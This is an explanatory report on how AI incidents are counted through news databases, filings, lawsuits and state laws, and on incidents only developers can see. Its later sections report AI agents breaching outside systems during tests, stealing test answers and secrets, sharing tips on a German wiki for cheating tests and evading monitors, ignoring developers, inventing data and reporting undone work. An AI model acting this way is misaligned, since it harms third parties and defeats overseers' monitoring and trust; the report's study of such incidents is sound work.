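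Journalists cannot get California's reports through public-records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but those copies may omit what companies describe as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

The summary due in January will contain only anonymised, combined information. Suppose it gives a total of three incidents, and a researcher has found five possible ones in the news. The researcher may not be able to tell how many of the three, if any, are among the five. Without that number, nobody could use capture–recapture to estimate how many incidents both sources had missed. A total of zero could mean that no event met the thresholds, or that developers failed to report the ones that did. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, and Illinois has until January 2029.

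## What do news and public reports already reveal about AI harms?

With so few official figures, outsiders mostly rely on databases that draw on the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, where editors check reports that people send in, and the OECD's monitor, which uses software to search the news and sort what it finds. Together they list thousands of events, few of which seem serious enough for the state frontier-model laws to cover. But neither database applies all the checks that CFOI staff apply to logging deaths, so their totals are much less reliable than CFOI's.

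### A database edited by people

An entry in the AI Incident Database usually begins when someone reads an article about an AI system causing harm and submits it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest came from anonymous ones. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, court filings or social media posts. Most contributors submit what they happen to come across, though a few set up keyword alerts or search in other languages with translation software.

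Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident under the database's definition. If it does, they attach it to the incident's existing entry or, if there is none, create one with a number, a title, a date and the names of those who allegedly developed the system, deployed it or suffered harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 4,743 reports attached to 962 incidents in March 2025. That is about five per incident, but some had only one and the most covered had 58.

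An entry in the AI Incident Database does not establish that the AI system was to blame, and many titles include "allegedly" or "reportedly". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by people who have worked on the database, argues that some uncertainty about causes and harms is unavoidable.

They also describe events that are hard to fit into a single entry. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The exact start and end of the harm are unclear, and editors could reasonably count one incident or one for each family. A more recent entry, in Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation software reportedly banned by mistake. That entry counts as one incident, as does an entry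 about a single faked photograph.

The database's numbering reached 1618 at the end of July 2026. Editors had added 148 incidents in three months, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's earlier roundup.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor's software retrieves the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor gives the event the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the monitor labels the event a hazard, even if its summary suggested an incident.

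Another model writes a title and summary from up to three articles and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. The software then finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on December 5, 2026, up from about 18,935 around November 10, an increase of about 29 entries a day. In mid-2026, 37% of its 14,530 entries were hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

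Some of these hazards are only opinions. Five of the eight entries dated December 5 were hazards, including warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and from an investor in the AI company Anthropic. The list for December 4 had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused partly by investors' fears about AI and encryption. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the monitor also labeled as an incident a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police had stopped before the victim lost any money.

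The monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may treat a later article about the same harm as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found what seemed to be eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

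They still argue that the databases give a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. This is probably true of a cleaned-up list, but a researcher who took the 77 entries as a minimum number of individual cases in the news would have been wrong by a factor of about 25.

Automated searching finds many incidents that human contributors miss. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection. Screening out entries without actual harm and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and matched nothing in the other two databases, more than twice the 2,872 incidents in those two combined. The 6,129 figure may be somewhat too high if some duplicates were missed.

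### Which of the logging checks are missing?

The table compares the two databases with CFOI.

| Step | CFOI | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding cases | State staff search the news and collect official records | Contributors send articles, and editors do some searches | Software searches the news every day |
| Deciding what counts | Staff compare documents with a written definition | Editors compare reports with a written definition | Language models compare articles with a written definition |
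| Removing duplicates | Staff and software match names and other details | Editors group reports about the same event | Software and language models compare summaries |
| Second independent document | Required, unless a questionnaire confirms the case or officials make an exception | Not required | Not required |
| Asking the parties | Staff send questionnaires and telephone if necessary | Companies can submit a response | No |

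The last two rows show the most important differences. An AI incident entry can be based on one news story, like the entry for the Waymo taxi on the tracks in Phoenix. Under CFOI's rules, an editor would have looked for a second document, such as the transit agency's record of the car.

Requiring a second document would make the AI Incident Database more reliable but less complete. Editors could instead mark incidents with only one independent source, much as the Alaska researchers reported their doubtful logging deaths separately.

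The editors of the AI Incident Database have invited companies to respond, and since 2023 they have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. By March 2025, only 5.8% of the incidents added since the tagging began had such a response, according to Richards and colleagues. Many incidents involving large technology companies had none, so uncertainty about whom to ask can explain only some of the missing responses.

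Without follow-up, we often can't tell which AI system was involved. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. When a fake video of a celebrity promotes a scam on Facebook, journalists can name Facebook, but they rarely know which tool made the video. Even if a government published every developer's incident reports, nobody could match the cases with unknown developers to those reports.

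### How incidents drop out before anyone counts them

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. First, someone has to detect the harm, but an applicant refused a loan may never learn that people in the next district got one. Second, someone has to attribute the refusal to the software rather than the applicant's finances. Third, someone has to record what happened, and the record has to survive.

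Fourth, the record has to reach someone willing to report it, such as a journalist or a campaign group. Fifth, a contributor or the search software has to find the report. Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. In the example, nobody reports the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone noticing the pattern.

If every filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% would pass all six. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they must vary widely between kinds of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city would probably pass every filter, but harm from the credit-scoring model might not pass the first.

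A death certificate helps a logger's death get past some of these filters, but most AI harms have no equivalent record. Like news reports of injuries, the databases over-represent dramatic events. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases also over-represent events reported in English and miss slow or widely spread harms. An AI system that makes thousands of slightly unfair decisions may do more damage than a chatbot that insults one student, but the insult is much easier to report as a news story.

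The OECD's monitor is probably less skewed towards English-language coverage than the AI Incident Database. Its entries for December 4 and 5 included events in South Korea, Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil. But it gets its stories from what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets, so it may still miss harms that only a small local newspaper or website has covered.

### A few people do most of the searching

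Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitters had supplied over 70% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Two of the seven were the AIAAIC database and "Anonymous", which may have been many people. The other five were named individuals, who together supplied 52% of all the incidents. Most submitters contribute only once, according to Richards and colleagues, and the most frequent submitters have been editors of the database.

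Relying on a few people is not necessarily a problem, since CFOI also depends on a small number of state employees. But each of them must cover a particular state and keep looking until the year's deadline, whereas nobody is responsible for finding, say, every AI incident in Indonesia. If an editor becomes interested in something else, the database may stop recording a kind of harm that is still happening.

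Atherton, the most frequent submitter in Agarwal and Nene's data, describes seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searching back through the local news for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

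The Kosovo search also suggests how much the database misses elsewhere. Local media had already reported these incidents, so they had passed the first four filters, but nobody had submitted them to the database. One editor found them by searching one small country's news. Similar searches in larger countries would probably find many more, though Kosovo may have had an unusual number because of the election.

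The news sources are concentrated too. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the *Guardian*'s website supplied the most reports, followed by those of the *Verge* and the *New York Times*, and all of the top eight were American or British. Their journalists cover other countries, but they are more likely to notice a harm in London or San Francisco.

### Why the number of incidents is rising

Booth reports that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 was higher than for all of 2024. AI systems may have become more harmful, but the total could also have risen because journalists wrote more about AI or because more people used it. Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the increase.

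The OECD has found that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because thousands of articles about new models or stock prices would also reduce that share. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, divides reports from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If journalists write much more about fake videos, the share of stories about privacy can fall even if just as many people have their privacy violated.

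Wider use of chatbots can raise the number of harms even when the share of bad responses falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third.

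These estimates are rough because they rely on percentages that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots and their users behave similarly. Still, news stories are clearly of little use for measuring this kind of harm. Both databases contain only a handful of individual cases, and nearly all involve someone who died or was physically harmed.

General stories can also distort a count of the people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry in the AI Incident Database described. Their estimated total rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms.

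Recent totals are also incomplete. Editors keep adding older incidents, so the figures for past years change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. One entry from the summer of 2026 concerns a stroke that a patient suffered during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI navigation system. A count of 2025 incidents made early in 2026 will miss cases like this, while editors have had years to add cases to the 2022 count. This delay would make the recent rise look smaller than it was, whereas growing media attention would make it look larger.

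### Complaints that never reach the news

If an AI agent deletes someone's files, newspapers are unlikely to cover it, but the user may post a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched for such posts on X (formerly Twitter) between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

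The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or shock, and had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. They call the remaining posts "transcripts", although some did not contain one.

A more capable model then scored each post from 0 to 9. A post with a claim but no evidence scored 2. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that was better explained by scheming or related behaviour than by an ordinary mistake, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 9 required unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

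Most of the evidence was only moderately strong. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Many incidents involved software agents that went beyond their permissions, ignored instructions to stop, or reported work they had not done. The researchers found no catastrophes. Most of the resulting harm was minor or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost data.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply talking about the subject more, the researchers compared this increase with the growth in posts over the same period. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

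The model's scoring is one reason to be cautious about the total of 895. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts that two experts had also scored, and it agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But a test on 52 posts can't detect small error rates, which matter with so many posts. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 500, it would produce about 367 false reports, or 41% of the total.

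Mistakes at a constant rate would not explain the 4.9-fold rise, however, because they would have increased only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts. AI systems may have become more likely to misbehave, but companies also released several new agents during these months, and more people were letting software act on their files and accounts. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, because they don't know how many times people used the agents without a problem.

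People can also fake screenshots or leave out the instructions that led to the behaviour. Links to shared conversations are harder to fake, but they don't show what an agent did outside the chat. Even a genuine transcript may not show whether the software was pursuing a different goal or had misunderstood the request. X has unusually many users who work in technology, so the study probably captured more problems with coding tools than with software in schools or hospitals.

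The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, but it missed fewer harms than that suggests. Some of the posts described misbehaviour that did no damage, and the database excludes some near misses. Still, the study found many real problems that journalists had not reported, much as the survey of farmers found close calls with falling trees that no newspaper or hospital had recorded.

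### Comparing the news with companies' own filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks to their business. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with their list of 9,001 AI incidents, 1,901 of which involved a company that had filed reports both before and after the event. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that matched its incident.

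| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Even the incidents in the first row may be missing from the filings, because the researchers counted a general warning as a match. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk, so the researchers counted the incident as disclosed. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

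Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk.

These omissions may not be violations, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one harmful chatbot conversation makes little difference to Alphabet's profits. Employers, by contrast, must report most deaths to OSHA, so the 1.7% is not comparable with the share of logging deaths in OSHA's files. Still, someone who relied on securities filings would learn of almost none of the individual incidents in the news.

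The researchers also could not estimate how many harms appear in filings but not in the news, because they started with incidents from news-based databases and looked for them in the filings. They had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### What lawsuits add

A lawsuit can make evidence public that a journalist could not otherwise obtain. The people suing may have the victim's phone or account, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. A judge may also investigate the harm directly. Several recent entries in the AI Incident Database concern lawyers who cited cases that AI tools had invented. In some of these, the court identified the false citations, which is much stronger evidence than an anonymous post.

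The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* contains details that a news report of Adam Raine's death could not have included. Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family found the conversations on his phone, and his parents filed the complaint in California that August. It quotes the conversations and alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the conversations were allowed to continue. OpenAI denied responsibility and replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

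A complaint and the company's reply each present one side's case, and each side can choose the messages that help it. A news story that repeats the complaint is not a second independent source. But the two filings together reveal much more about what the chatbot did than a death certificate or a local news story would. They also show that the company's records might help settle the question.

Lawsuits cover only a small and unusual selection of harms. Someone has to suspect that an AI system was involved, find a lawyer and have a loss large enough to justify the cost. Raine's parents could sue because they had found his conversations, but a family that could not unlock the phone might never learn that it had grounds to sue. Cases can also end before much evidence becomes public, since a company that settles may never have to produce its internal documents in court.

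The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. This would provide stronger evidence for some incidents, but rulings often come years after the harm, and a case that settles may never produce one.

The threat of lawsuits may also discourage companies from keeping good records. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that writes a frank account of how its AI system harmed someone may later have to give that account to the victim's lawyers. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents to a shared collection, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted.

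## What happens when the developer holds the only evidence?

Outsiders can usually find a logging death because it meets three conditions: the death is visible, the cause is recognisable (a tree or log crushed the logger), and someone other than the employer, such as a coroner or sheriff, records it. The self-employed logger who died at a Kentucky sawmill had no employer to report his death, but it met all three conditions and the state's programme counted it.

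An AI harm can fail any of them. Suppose an investor asks an AI agent for a company's past earnings, and the agent can't find the figures, so it makes them up. If they look plausible, the investor may lose money without noticing that anything went wrong. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that invented earnings data in this way, though there is no sign that anyone lost money.

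Other harms are visible but have no recognisable cause. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its staff had studied more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but they did not know which model had been used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggestions proved wrong five days later, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test. Anyone who had added the breach to a database before then would have had to list the developer as unknown.

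Sometimes only the developer has a record. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. These were near misses at most, but if they had led to harm, the evidence of the cause would have been only in OpenAI's system records.

### Four reasons for silence

A developer might fail to report an incident because its staff have not noticed it, because they do not think it is the kind of event to report, because no law requires them to report it, or because they want to hide it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, but they are more likely to learn about the incident in some than in others. For example, an employee can tell a journalist about an incident only if they know it happened.

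| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | Cruise, and then a federal regulator with Cruise's video | Later that month |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents took over pages of a German wiki | From May 2026 | The wiki's moderators saw the edits by June, and independent researchers traced them to OpenAI | Early September 2026 |
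| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, in the week of July 13 | July 16 (OpenAI's role on July 21) |
| Agents in a British government test targeted outsiders | July 25–28, 2026 | The government testers, on July 28 | August 2026 |

### Incidents the developer did not notice

Anthropic found out about its models' break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's staff began reviewing 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. They found six runs in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Four of these runs affected the same organisation, where the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic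 and the firm that ran the test environment had both believed the environment was cut off from the internet.

When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three victim organisations, and they had not detected the intrusions either. So from April until late July, these incidents were probably not on anyone's list.

One of them did leave a public trace. A Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. Someone studying the registry could have found out about the removal, but would have had little reason to suspect that the package came from a safety test at Anthropic.

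These incidents were hard to find even for Anthropic, which held all the evidence. Only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in, so if Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one.

Some people at OpenAI noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but others did not. In late May, one team saw an agent using an internal system as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but those on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*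 (2026). The tests resumed, and within days the agents had breached Hugging Face.

Another alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI's staff connected the activity to the breach that Hugging Face had announced. California's reporting deadline would start when "the developer" discovered the problem, but that date is hard to determine. A company could argue that one team's observation in May did not count as discovery.

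A tester can also hold the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour.

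Outsiders had seen part of this. One agent created fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. To the maintainer, this would have looked like an ordinary attack by strangers. The maintainer would have struggled to work out that a British government test was responsible, let alone which company's model AISI was testing.

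AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so most of this counts as near misses. But it detected the activity through its general security monitoring, because it had no system for monitoring the test in real time. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### Incidents no law requires the developer to report

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the law may not have required it to. Arnold and Llerena examined whether the California, New York and Illinois laws covered the breach and concluded "arguably no". Under all three laws, an incident without death, injury or enormous damage can only fall under the deception category, and the breach had to meet every part of that category's definition to be covered.

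A lawyer would first have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceptive. But they may have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to conceal what they did.

The laws also exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on an uninvolved company.

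The hardest part is showing that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more feasible, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses in the legal definition.

OpenAI's technical report in August added facts that Arnold and Llerena did not have. According to Axios, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. These facts strengthen the argument that the models undermined OpenAI's controls. They are much weaker evidence that the models deceived the company or made a catastrophe materially more likely, so the legal answer is still doubtful.

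Arnold and Llerena also listed questions that outsiders could not answer in July, such as how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The public learned about the May and June warnings because OpenAI published them five weeks later. Even a mandatory report might not have included them, because California requires so little detail.

### The German wiki

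For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki with few remaining users, to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests and avoiding human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. According to a timeline quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents posted test edits on another wiki on May 11 and links on DseWiki from May 24.

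The pages in this event were public from the start, and the wiki's moderators began deleting them in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can put a company's name in a username. The moderators had a record of the edits but no reliable way to tell who was responsible.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, supplied stronger evidence in early September. It found that the activity had stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they were right, someone at OpenAI probably knew by about July. Reuters reported that employees had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

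OpenAI gave its reason in a statement on September 5, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company said it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model did not do what people intended, and as similar to cases it had already published. It had treated misalignment mainly as a research question to discuss in papers and in the documents that accompany new models. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. OpenAI had instead handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and announced its role the day after making the connection.

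Part of this explanation is credible. OpenAI had published earlier examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and no American law clearly required it to report the wiki. But the explanation does not cover OpenAI's response to Congress. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked whether the company knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer. On July 28, OpenAI had written that it had found no other activity as severe or as large. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not have learned about the wiki from it.

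The available evidence does not show whether OpenAI's managers thought the episode was unimportant or wanted to avoid more bad publicity, and different managers could have had different reasons. It is also unclear whether the formal channel failed. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, the regulator knew about the episode before the public did. Otherwise, OpenAI may have sent the report because of the news coverage.

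A company can unintentionally hide an event by the way it files it. McGregor points out that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain similar information but don't describe it as harm. If asked for its list of incidents, such a company might provide a short one, much as a count of loggers by occupation leaves out the men who drove the log trucks.

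On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary procedure and described six more cases. Any employee can now flag a case for review and appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them. OpenAI intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer.

OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six cases happened in October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case, and the public didn't hear about it for almost a year.

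### Facts that Cruise hid

The clearest case of concealment is older and involves a robotaxi. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and did so the next day. It filed a second report on October 11. Cruise did not mention the dragging in either report, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It first included the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

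Cruise gave NHTSA a complete copy of the crash video on October 3. That morning, its employees had tried to show NHTSA the video, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing, and the employees did not mention the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes these events and announced a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024. Cruise had already agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

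California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given Cruise permission to operate. According to the suspension order in the files of CPUC (2023), the state's utilities regulator, Cruise showed the DMV only footage that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, which its spokesperson identified to CalMatters as NHTSA, and received the full video on October 13. Cruise's omission came to light because two regulators talked to each other and one of them had the full video.

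NHTSA had a report of the crash within a day, but the report left out the worst thing the car did. A count of crashes would not have revealed the omission. A researcher who matched the report with a news story by date and place would have counted the match as a success. Matching can find cases missing from a list, but it can reveal what a report omits only if the second document includes it.

Cruise later reviewed its past reports and found four others that needed more detail about the automated system's role. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that the company did not often conceal serious injuries, though it conducted the review itself.

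### Models used only inside a company

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an internal research model. Nobody outside the company can post a screenshot of such a model misbehaving or complain about it as a customer, so most of the sources used for AI incident databases are useless for finding out what it does.

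Arnold and Llerena expect this problem to grow. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. Their internal versions are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. If developers increasingly use these models for their own research, the gap between what they know and what outsiders know could widen.

Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face breach because the agents attacked a company other than OpenAI, and its staff were watching for intruders. The same agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. If they had stopped there, OpenAI would have been the only victim and the only witness. OpenAI brought in outside reviewers after the breach, but Nolan reports that it let them review only about a week of events and spend only a few days in its offices.

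Three of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September seem to have stayed within its systems. In one of these, a model aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training. In the other three cases, agents left or tried to leave traces on public websites, for example by uploading files to hosting services. An outsider might have found one of those files, but it would have looked like any other upload.

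Harm from an internal model could also appear later in a different product. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased agent to write the code that trains a public chatbot. The agent introduces an error and covers it up, and the chatbot then gives some users dangerous medical advice. Journalists might find the injured users and correctly blame the chatbot, but no one could trace the error to the agent without the developer's system records.

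### Why two good lists can miss a third of incidents

Capture–recapture can go badly wrong when some incidents have no chance of appearing on either list.

Suppose 150 serious AI incidents happen in a year, and 50 of them leave nothing that outsiders can find. One team searches news reports and another searches court files. Of the other 100 incidents, the first team finds 60 and the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the usual formula gives:

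60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different incidents. They will conclude that they missed 20, but they actually missed 70.

The error comes from treating the second list as a fair sample of all incidents. The news team found 30 of the 50 incidents in the court files, or 60%, so the formula assumes that it found 60% of everything. But it found only 60 of the 150 incidents, which is 40%. Searching harder does not help:

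| Incidents on the news list | Incidents on the court list | On both | Found in total | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| 90 | 80 | 72 | 98 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the last row, both teams have found every incident that outsiders could find. Their lists are identical, so they would reasonably conclude that nothing is missing. They would get the same estimate if there were 500 invisible incidents instead of 50.

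A margin of error would not reveal the problem to the teams either. With lists of 60 and 50, chance would typically produce an overlap of between 27 and 33, and therefore an estimate between 91 and 111. To reach 150, the overlap would have to fall to 20, which would almost never happen by chance. But if the teams failed to match ten of the 30 shared incidents, perhaps because one list gave the developer as unknown, they would arrive at the correct total of 150 by mistake.

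Some logging deaths also leave no evidence of a link with work, such as when an informal worker's family describes the accident as a mishap at home, but there are probably few of them. If there were two among 52 deaths, the estimate would be about 4% too low, compared with 33% in the AI example. That example assumes that outsiders cannot find 50 of 150 AI incidents, but nobody knows the real share.

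### How much victims, leaks and lawsuits reveal

The recent cases also give some reason to think that few serious incidents stay hidden for long. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder in its systems, and volunteers traced the wiki edits to OpenAI. Employees talked to Reuters even though, by their account, executives had wanted them to keep quiet.

One discovery can also lead to others. OpenAI's announcement followed Hugging Face's and prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three incidents. In the following weeks, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The wiki story showed people what to look for in traces that had been public all along. Volunteers found the first new site within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and within days researchers had identified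 similar activity on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

Prosecutors, like courts, can demand a company's internal documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 more lawsuits awaiting the outcome. He also mentions a settlement by Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

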